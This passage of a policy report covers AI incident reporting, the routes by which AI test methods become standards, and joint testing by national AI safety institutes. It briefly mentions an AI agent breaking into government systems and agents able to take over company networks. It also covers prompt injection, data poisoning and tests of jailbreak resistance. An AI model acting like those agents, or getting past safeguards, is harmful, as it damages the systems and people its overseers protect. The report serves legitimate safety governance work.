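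The British government is also considering how operators could report near misses. The Cabinet Office said in October that it would work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and the operators. The institute's own incident is a good argument for including near misses. Other laboratories could learn a great deal from it, but a rule limited to actual harm would not have covered it.

Near-miss reporting works best when people don't expect to be punished for what they report. American pilots, for example, can report mistakes confidentially to NASA and often gain some protection from penalties. The Australian review also recommends considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could make a developer criminally liable for what its agents do. Such an offence might encourage better monitoring, but a company that fears prosecution will also consult its lawyers before reporting an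 incident to the government. Australia could reduce this conflict by giving some legal protection to companies that report by the deadline.

### A new AI incident body or an expanded CERT

One argument for a dedicated AI incident body is that CERTs have little experience with model behaviour. A CERT can find the vulnerability an AI agent exploited, but it may not be able to read the agent's records, rerun its task or judge whether it would do the same thing elsewhere. Many AI incidents also don't involve cybersecurity, such as a hospital chatbot mistakenly recommending ten times the safe dose of a drug, and a CERT would be an odd place to report them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in 2024 that such cases fall between existing regulators, and urged the UK's technology department to build its own capacity to monitor, investigate and respond to AI incidents.

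But a victim usually doesn't know at first whether an AI is involved. The maintainers of the software project saw false accounts and suspicious code, which could just as well have come from a human. If victims had to choose between two hotlines, some would choose the wrong one, and the Australian case shows how long a message can take to get from one office to another. A new body would also need people on call at night and trusted contacts in other countries, which CERTs have built up over decades.

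The two approaches are easier to combine than the debate suggests. In 2023 Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which hosts the original CERT, added an AI security incident response team. The Trump administration also leaned towards extending existing arrangements. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, it told CISA to add AI to its instructions for handling incidents and proposed a centre under Homeland Security for sharing information about AI threats. In Britain, the NCSC and the institute are already planning a response together. The government there warns that an incident involving AI agents could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.

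Extending the CERT seems the better choice for agents that attack computers. The CERT would take every report and run the immediate response, with the institute's specialists on call to examine the model. Each frontier developer would name a contact who is available at any hour and has the authority to stop its agents. Under such a system, OpenAI could have called the Australian Signals Directorate on 12 August. The directorate could have warned Services Australia the same day, while the institute asked OpenAI for the agent's records and checked whether other agents had behaved the same way.

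Regulators who know the field should keep handling harm that wasn't caused by an attack, such as the medicines regulator when a chatbot recommends a harmful dose. They could send copies of their reports to the institute, which could look for the same fault in other products. If there were many such reports and they kept involving the same few models, the argument for a separate body would be stronger.

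When an institute's own test causes damage, the institute should not be the only specialist available to respond. The government could arrange in advance for an outside investigator to take over, with full access to the records and a say in when testing resumes. METR is one candidate, but it also examines incidents at Anthropic and tests Anthropic's models by agreement with the company. A foreign institute is another, provided its government is willing to publish criticism of an ally.

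## How test methods become standards

In October 2026 the US centre, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends, among other things, that they watch for unexpected activity, keep the evidence, strengthen containment before restarting an agent, and notify both the government and the people affected. This is sensible advice after the Medicare break-in and the UK institute's own incident, but all ten practices are voluntary.

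Practices like these can become binding, usually after other organisations adopt and rewrite them. Governments disagree about whether an institute should write the standards itself, supply the science to the bodies that write them, or leave the job to industry.

### From a method to a requirement

Suppose a model answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, and a bank wants to know how much to trust that number. This starts as a research problem. CAISI has published a statistical method for it, a generalised linear mixed model, which accounts for some questions being harder than others. The centre tried the method on results from 22 frontier models on three common benchmarks and found that it often measured the uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. At this stage the researchers decide what to recommend, and other testers can choose whether to use it.

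Next, an agency picks the methods it considers sound for its guidance. It asks the public for comments, any of which it can reject, and publishes the guidance under its own name.

The members of a standards body decide whether a test method becomes a technical standard. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, in which each country has one vote. A draft generally needs approval from two-thirds of the participating countries that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 32 participating countries vote, nine can block the draft. The United States has the same single vote as every other country, although most of the leading AI developers are based there.

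| Step | What it produces | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Research | A method anyone may use | The researchers |
| Guidance | Advice from an agency | The agency, after public comment |
| Technical standard | A specification agreed through a formal process | Members of a standards body, by vote |
| Requirement | A duty in a law or contract | Lawmakers, regulators or buyers |

Some methods skip some of the four steps. A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets companies accused of violating its AI rules cite their use of NIST's guidance on generative AI in their defence. This gives the guidance legal weight in Texas, although it never became a technical standard. A bank could also give a line of the guidance legal weight by writing it into a contract with a software supplier.

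Institutes have good reason to care about the later steps. CEPA, a Washington think tank that studies European policy, warns that companies could face overlapping and confusing tests if every government develops its own standards. International standards are the usual remedy, but they may be useless if the people who write them have never tested a frontier model. Outside the AI companies, many of the people with that experience work at institutes.

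### The United States hands its drafts to industry

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, is general enough to suit almost any organisation. Organisations that follow it assign responsibility for AI risks, and identify, measure and deal with those risks. NIST published a version for generative AI in July 2024 and now lists a concept note for one on critical infrastructure.

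The American institute wrote more specific guidance about frontier models. Its draft on managing misuse risk, published in July 2024 and revised in January 2025, asked developers to predict before building a model how people might misuse it, and to have the risk under control before releasing it. Developers could disagree with much of this, because it affects whether they launch a product.

Under its new name, the centre turned to a less contentious subject, how to run a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The draft is mainly for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI, though the centre hopes it will also help people who buy AI systems. In November the centre released its draft on measuring uplift, announced in NIST's *Towards Best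 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

AI agents are the newest subject. Besides the October practices, NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November that names and classifies attacks on agents and the defences against them. NIST wants this shared vocabulary to inform other standards. The aim is modest but useful, because two laboratories' figures can't be compared if one counts a hidden instruction in an email as "hijacking" and the other counts only attacks that take over the whole agent.

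NIST has also tried to shorten the route from draft to formal standard through its "zero drafts" project, which began in March 2025. NIST first publishes a concept paper, then proposes a text, revises it after more comments and submits it to a standards body as a proposal (ANSI, 2025). Committees normally start without a draft and can spend the first months arguing over what the standard should cover. NIST has been working on two of the four topics it first offered: documentation of models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems.

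The testing draft will go to INCITS/AI, which NIST describes as the "private sector-led committee" that represents the United States at SC 42. The American answer to the dispute is therefore mixed. Government scientists write the first version, but NIST gives up control when the text could start to matter internationally, because an industry-led committee decides what to do with it and other countries then vote.

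The government's most important new test, a benchmark of hacking abilities, can't become a standard this way because it is classified, and committee members can't vote on a test they aren't allowed to read. ANSI's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies the order's benchmarking of these abilities as particularly relevant to people who work on standards.

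### Britain's security code becomes a European standard

Britain's clearest success began with its cyber agency, the NCSC, which published guidelines for secure AI development with CISA in November 2023. In January 2025 the technology department turned this approach into a voluntary code of practice for AI cybersecurity. The government then took the code to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, which isn't an EU body and still has British members.

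In April 2025, ETSI published a technical specification that covers an AI system's whole life. It has 13 principles, which ETSI (2025) broke down into 72 items that a company can track. National standards organisations then voted on a full European standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI (2026) announced on 14 January 2026, less than a year after the British code. According to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the standard builds on both the code and the earlier guidelines.

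The standard sets baseline requirements against attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from) and indirect prompt injection. A hospital buying a chatbot could write the standard into the contract. It would help much less in determining whether the chatbot's underlying model could design a weapon. The scope in ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2026) also excludes academics who build and test AI systems purely for research.

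Its subject probably explains much of its speed. Security specialists had decades of experience with controlling access, tracking software components and planning for breaches, and much of that applies to AI. They had far less to invent than a committee trying to specify how to measure loss of control.

The UK institute, AISI, has taken up that harder subject. On 12 October 2026 it published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, three weeks after the prime minister committed Britain to work towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. The institute argues that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. It proposes to work out new practices with developers and others, and these could "later inform formal technical standards".

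The paper also states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". Only Parliament could give it the power to do so, but the wording still makes sense for a body that, by the Telegraph's account, had regained access to unreleased models only the day before. A developer may speak more freely about a failed safeguard if it doesn't expect the conversation to lead to a legal duty.

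Developers can't rely on that for ever, though, because the institute doesn't control what Parliament does with its work. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a group of MPs, published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in Britain's approach. They include the lack of legal powers over access to models and the lack of independent checks on companies' safety claims. If Parliament legislated on either, officials would need to define an adequate test, and the institute's best practice would be the obvious text to copy.

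### The European Union starts with the law

EU lawmakers set the duties first, then asked others to supply the details. For frontier models, those details are in a code of practice that most of the leading developers signed. The AI Office organised the drafting, independent experts chaired it, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the safety chapter's drafters described "difficult trade-offs" and several rounds of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts. They hoped the chapter would be a starting point for global standards.

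Under the AI Act, developers can use the code to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. The code is not itself a technical standard, because no standards body voted on it. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's official journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers.

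In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write harmonised standards for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. The standards were to cover topics including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The two bodies missed the deadline of the end of April 2025. The first draft to reach public enquiry, on quality management, did so in October 2025.

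The late standards helped delay the law itself. Companies complained that they couldn't prepare for rules without knowing what counted as compliance, and lawmakers postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027. The act will now take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an online briefing updated in October 2026. The duties on frontier models rested on the code instead, so the missing standards didn't delay them.

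In October 2026 the Commission proposed broader changes to standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time for a European standard from six years to four. The proposal would also clarify when the Commission can use "common specifications", which stand in for missing standards, and let companies use interim drafts to help show that they comply.

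Four years is still a long time in AI. A committee that started when ChatGPT came out, at the end of November 2022, would only just have finished. In that time, AI has gone from a chatbot that could barely use other software to agents that can take over a company network.

### Japan and Singapore at ISO/IEC

Countries without frontier developers have another reason to work on international standards, because one vote in SC 42 may give them more influence than a small testing team would. Japan was active in SC 42 well before it had an institute. A Japanese expert, Fumihiro Maruyama, led the working group that produced ISO/IEC's collection of AI use cases, first published in 2021.

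Since then, both countries have worked on matching up different documents. In 2024 the Japanese institute and NIST published comparisons, called crosswalks, between Japan's AI guidelines for business and the American framework. Singapore has done the same for its AI Verify testing framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organisations. A Singaporean company that has tested its chatbot with AI Verify can use the crosswalk to see which parts of the ISO standard it has covered. This saves the company work but doesn't change the standard.

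Singapore may have more to offer on test methods. In July 2026 its institute published an essay on how to test a whole AI system rather than just the model inside it. The essay, which AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises, recommends realistic test environments, representative data and a mix of human and automated grading. An international standard for testing whole systems would suit the many countries that deploy chatbots built on foreign models. Outsiders can't easily tell how much either institute has shaped any ISO/IEC text, because the working drafts aren't public and finished standards don't list who wrote which sentence.

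### Testing by outside experts

Institutes often say their work informs standards. One way to check this is to trace a single requirement back to its source. Testing by outside experts is a good requirement to trace because institutes do this kind of testing and have argued for it.

Governments and companies were discussing independent testing of AI systems before national AI safety institutes existed. In July 2023, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would have independent experts test their systems before release. That October, shortly before the Bletchley summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which described practices for developers, including external evaluations.

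At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed safety commitments that included considering results from outside evaluators as appropriate, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Five months later, the UK's AI Security Institute argued that independent tests benefit everyone and that state testers can add knowledge about national security that others lack.

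The requirement became firmer in 2025. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code must use qualified independent evaluators for their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. California's SB 53 is weaker because it only requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by disclosing that.

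No public document shows that the drafters of either text took the requirement from an institute. Institute staff may have influenced them in meetings, and the AI Office, which counts as Europe's institute, ran the drafting of the code. But the companies' promise to the White House is an earlier source, and the drafters could also have reached the idea without any institute. METR (2025) has marked which parts of a safety framework for developers derive from the European code, from SB 53 or from neither, but nobody has done the same for the texts that the code drew on.

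There is better evidence in cybersecurity. The British code of practice says that developers and the organisations running AI systems "should" use independent security testers with relevant skills. ETSI's specification kept the code's 13 principles, including the one on testing. In such documents, "should" marks a recommendation and "shall" a requirement, so a company with good reason can decline to use independent testers. The text came from a ministry and the cyber agency, and there is no sign that the institute wrote any of it.

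Institutes have had more visible influence on each other's guidance. In July 2026 their international network completed its first joint guidance, which builds on the US centre's January draft. That is quick for standard-setting, but the guidance is still advice that any institute could drop at any time.

### Standards for methods that keep changing

The science of these tests is young. In 2024 *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry group, called the measurement of AI safety "relatively immature". The tests have improved since then, but so have the models. OpenAI's models beat Zero Energy, the UK institute's hardest cyber range, the first time it was used. A standard that defined a safe model as one that fails on that range would have been out of date before a committee could vote on it.

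A bad standard can also do more harm than a bad test. Researchers can drop a test quickly, but once a standard is written into contracts and regulations, companies build their procedures around it and have a reason to resist changing it. A company that passed an outdated test could keep advertising its certificate.

NIST is responding by standardising the general approach. It says its planned draft on testing will give organisations concepts and a framework but "will not focus on specific TEVV methods" (testing, evaluation, verification and validation). The European code avoids the problem by telling developers to use the state of the art, so their duties become more demanding as methods improve.

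Both replies leave room for progress, but they make a standard less useful for settling disputes. A developer can follow a general framework perfectly while running an easy test, and can argue about what the state of the art is. A small regulator may struggle to prove the developer wrong.

Starting with what testers must report would be safer. Every result could state how many attempts the model had, how much computing power each attempt could use, whether the safeguards were on, and who paid the testers. These details would remain relevant as benchmarks change, and would let readers compare a test from 2026 with one from 2028. The Canadian institute has argued for something similar in an essay that AISI also summarises. It wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods, while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon or cheat on the test.

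Waiting for the science before setting a standard also has drawbacks, because lawmakers don't always wait. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European code, frontier developers are expected to plan for the risks of using powerful models inside the company. No technical standard defines a good plan for this, so each company largely decides for itself. An imperfect standard that a committee reviewed every year might be better than leaving the decision to each company.

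### Who writes the drafts

Committees on AI standards meet often, and the work is mostly unpaid. A large technology company can assign someone to it full-time, while a patients' charity might struggle to spare anyone for a day a month. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that 55% of the 143 members it counted on the European committee on AI standards worked for companies or consultancies. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

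A committee setting test standards for frontier models could favor developers even if every member acts honestly. Suppose it is deciding how long outside testers should have with a new model. Three developers say five days is enough. The only independent tester on the committee thinks it should be 30, but depends on those developers for contracts. The committee might settle on seven.

Defenders of industry's role reply that developers know their own systems best and are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Both points are true. Without the companies, a committee could easily demand a log that the software can't produce. Other groups can also take part. Civil rights groups sent the US centre their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in March 2026. On the same day, researchers submitted Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial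 Public Draft* (2026), which draws on their work on the reliability of AI agents.

But commenting gives outsiders much less influence than voting would, and they can't easily find out whether their comments had any effect. The centre said it didn't plan to publish the feedback on its January draft. Developers also have regular contact with its staff through testing agreements, so they need the public consultation less than a charity does.

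Institutes could change this balance without writing the standards themselves. They could send their own testers to the committees, since these testers have no product to sell and have had inside access to several companies' models. They could pay for academics and small charities to attend. The US centre could also publish every comment on its drafts, with a line explaining why it accepted or rejected each. This would cost little and would show how often the centre accepted developers' comments.

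## Whether countries can rely on one another's tests

Testing frontier models is expensive, and most governments will never employ as many testers as Britain does. They could use other countries' results instead, if they can get them and have good reason to trust them. Institutes have worked on this together since 2024, and their joint tests show that two laboratories can easily get different results when testing the same model.

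### A network without powers

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its founding members were the institutes, or equivalent offices, of Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network's *Mission statement* (2024) calls the members "technical organisations". They can run tests together and agree on advice, but the network can't order a member to test a model, hand over a result or accept another member's result. As Thurnherr notes in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), members committed at the first meeting to share research and test results "as appropriate", which lets each member decide what to share.

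The network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, or NAAIMES, since December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* reports that members confirmed the new name at a meeting in San Diego early that month. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same meeting. Some sources date the change to February 2026, probably because of a joint publication on 13 February, which the US centre announced in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026).

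In that February publication, members agreed that testers should state how uncertain their results are and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. But UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists what information to share as an open question.

The network's first guidance, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), followed in July. It tells testers to grade all answers the same way, but lets them vary the instructions they give each model if they want to see its best performance. The guidance covers only automatically graded tests. It leaves out tests of safeguards, experiments on how much a model helps a novice, and the interpretation of results, and it refers readers elsewhere for the problems specific to testing AI agents. The members have so far agreed mainly on the easier subjects, and several of the remaining ones are among those that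 worry governments most. AISI says the members will pay particular attention to agents next.

### Three joint tests

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024. They gave Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, the same public benchmarks and compared scores. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports these results:

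| Tester | School maths, first score | School maths, after corrections | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7 |

The two gaps had different causes. In mathematics, the laboratories differed in how their software picked out the model's final answer and how much text they let the model write. They found these differences by exchanging code and reading the model's answers together. Correcting them reduced the widest gap from 6.5 points to 1.6.

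The reading test scores differed because the Americans asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer refining their instructions, while the other two gave it basic ones. Nobody had made a mistake, but the model would have looked noticeably weaker to a government that saw only the British score than to one that saw only the American score.

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second test, which the Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates to February 2025. All the network's members except the United States took part. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), Vij, Chua and colleagues describe testing the safeguards of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Swahili. The questions covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual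 property and attempts to get past the safeguards. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker in the other languages than in English.

An AI model graded the answers first, and people who knew each language then checked them. The AI grader was often too lenient. On one set of questions in Japanese, human graders found 111 unacceptable answers out of 800, and the AI grader had caught only 52 of them.

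Human graders also disagreed with each other. When the testers asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection, a model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader thought the answer was too vague to be useful, but the French grader thought it was detailed enough to act on. But over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages came from real differences in what the models wrote.

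The third test was about AI agents. The network published it in July 2025 to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The same nine members took part, again without the United States. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on two parts of the test. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on hacking.

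For the first part, the testers gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Graders sometimes reached different verdicts on the same run, partly because they disagreed about what counted as harm. For example, they found it hard to say whether an agent should remove a patient's name before sending the patient's personal data to a doctor. AI graders' verdicts differed from people's in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the grader and the language.

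In the hacking part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office gave two open models 119 puzzles from two benchmarks, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. Most settings made little difference, but the choice of benchmark made a very large one. On the easier benchmark, 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's showed signs of a fault in the test computer, such as a missing file. The puzzles were still solvable, but both models might have scored higher if the test computer had been better maintained.

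Raising the limit on how much text the models could process from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens also barely helped them. Newer models can make use of far more, and the UK institute now allows 100 million tokens on one of its cyber ranges. If the members had all adopted the same fixed limit in 2025, their results could now all be misleading in the same way.

The three tests suggest that countries can rely on a foreign result when the testers also publish their settings and let others read the records. They are less informative about secret testing of new models, because none of the three reports mentions an unreleased model. The US has most of the leading developers, but its centre took part only in the first test.

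### What institutes could share

Thurnherr's paper proposes how the British and American institutes should decide what to share with the rest of the network. When information seems useful to share, they should check whether it might contain a company's secrets and whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or threaten national security. If neither is the case, they should share it. If either is, they should keep it from the network for now, though they might still give it to a trusted ally. They should decide unclear cases one by one.

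| Information | Benefit of sharing | Main risk | Thurnherr's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing software and standards | Others can start testing sooner | Low | Share by default |
| Detailed methods | More institutes can run the same test | A leak could show people how to draw out dangerous abilities | Case by case |
| Results, after a model's release | A common view of what models can do | Developers may trust the institute less | Case by case |
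| Results, before release | Early warning | Commercial rivals or hostile states may learn from a leak | Don't share with the whole network |
| Access to unreleased models | Independent checks | The same, and more serious | Don't share with the whole network |

The paper has no separate category for flaws in safeguards. A jailbreak that still works would fail the second question, since anyone who obtained it could use it. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, sharing the method is safer and helps other institutes check similar models for it.

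The more institutes hold such a secret, the more likely it is to leak. If each institute has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with two institutes and about 18% with ten (1 − 0.98^10).

This is a good argument for sharing the most sensitive results with one or two allies, as Britain and the United States have done with some joint evaluations. But the countries outside that group often have the fewest testers, so they would get the warning last. A compromise would be to tell all members quickly that a model has crossed a serious threshold, and give the technical details only to those that can protect them.

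### Sharing a result and recognising it

Mutual recognition means that countries accept each other's tests in place of their own. The European Union and the United States, for example, generally accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, so a factory doesn't need a visit from both. Sharing a result commits the recipient to much less. If Britain tells Australia that a model resisted 95% of attempts to make it help with fraud, Australian officials can ignore the figure, repeat the test or use it to plan a different one. If Australia had agreed to recognise British tests, it would have to accept the result in place of its own test.

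Governments would first need to agree on what counts as passing. The UK institute doesn't certify models as safe, so it has no passing result for another country to accept. The network's guidance doesn't cover how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is too dangerous to sell.

Countries' laws may also differ, so a test that works in one country may not work in another. In the second joint test, Canada's graders found that a question about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer made sense as a test of harmful behaviour, because the poem's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. The poem is still protected in Britain, where copyright normally lasts 70 years after the author's death, so an answer that is harmless in Canada could help someone break the law there.

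A country that recognised foreign tests would also want to inspect the foreign laboratory and be able to withdraw recognition if the laboratory's work became careless. Medicine regulators spent years checking each other's inspectors before relying on them. AI safety institutes are at an earlier stage, still trying to make their results comparable.

### Dividing the work

Suppose ten institutes each want to test 12 new models a year for four dangers. If they all work alone, they will run 480 tests. If they divide the work and a second institute repeats each test to check the result, they will need only 96. The second test is worth running, since Thurnherr warns that too much sharing could produce a research "monoculture", in which everyone repeats the same mistake.

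Smaller countries can also focus on their own languages and uses of AI, as Singapore does. An essay by the French institute, which AISI summarises, suggests that testers with few resources first ask what decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. By that measure, Kenya would gain little from repeating a British hacking test and much more from testing a health chatbot that Kenyans use.

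Secrecy is the most serious problem with this division, because a second institute can't repeat a test it isn't allowed to see. If the NSA told an ally that a model had passed its classified hacking test, the ally would have to trust the result without checking it. The joint tests give reason to be cautious about doing so. Even with public questions and an open model, three friendly laboratories initially got scores 6.5 points apart, and they found out why only by reading each other's code.

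National interest gives countries another reason to want to check each other's results. NIST says the US centre takes part in the network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and that it will "advocate for U.S. interests" there. An institute can promote its country's interests and still measure accurately. Outsiders can also check American findings about open Chinese models, since anyone can download the models and rerun the tests. They can't rerun tests on an unreleased American model, so that is where they most need someone else's results.

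China is not a member of the network. A separate Chinese association deals with foreign institutes, but network members have no regular way to learn about an unreleased Chinese model or an accident in a Chinese laboratory. They can test Chinese models only after the models become public.

Most poorer countries are also absent, and others have had to test their languages for them. Singapore's institute graded the Hindi part of the third exercise because India isn't a member. In the second exercise, Canada judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, although about 90% of native speakers live in southern and south-eastern China. These tests were much better than none, but an official in Delhi or Hong Kong would have good reason to want a local test as well.

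Countries therefore have a strong case for dividing up tests of open models and of dangers that are the same everywhere. Each country still needs a few testers who can repeat important foreign tests and look for problems specific to its own languages and laws. Sharing test environments would make this much cheaper. The UK institute estimates that one attempt at its simulated company network with an older Claude model costs $85 in model usage, so ten attempts would cost a foreign institute about $850. Building such a network from scratch can take months.

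### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to take cooperation beyond the network. In September 2026, Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that the prime minister was presenting Britain as an honest broker for a global agreement. On 30 November Burnham told a committee of MPs that he would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

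- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham has already given the UK institute part of the work. It is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He also offered its expertise to other countries, and to developers for independent evaluation of their models. The government's latest budget provides another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the announcement doesn't include the institute's share.

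The third aim would require the most from institutes. Many G20 countries have no team that could check a frontier developer, so they would have to hire a private tester or rely on a foreign institute, probably the British one. The UK institute is large for such a body, but it couldn't answer every government's questions about every model. Countries that relied on it would also depend indirectly on the US government, as the September dispute over British testing showed.

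The G20 would bring in China and India, which are not in the network. It would leave out Singapore, which led much of the joint testing, unless Britain invited it as a guest. Kenya also has no seat of its own, although the African Union has one.

Agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable among the obstacles. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China. Neither country is likely to let a foreign institute examine its unreleased models, so an agreement that required this would probably fail.

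A more modest agreement could still help institutes. Each government could name one office to receive urgent warnings about models, and promise to publish the test settings with every result it releases. China and the United States could accept both terms without showing anyone an unreleased model, and a country with only five testers would know whom to call and which results it could repeat.
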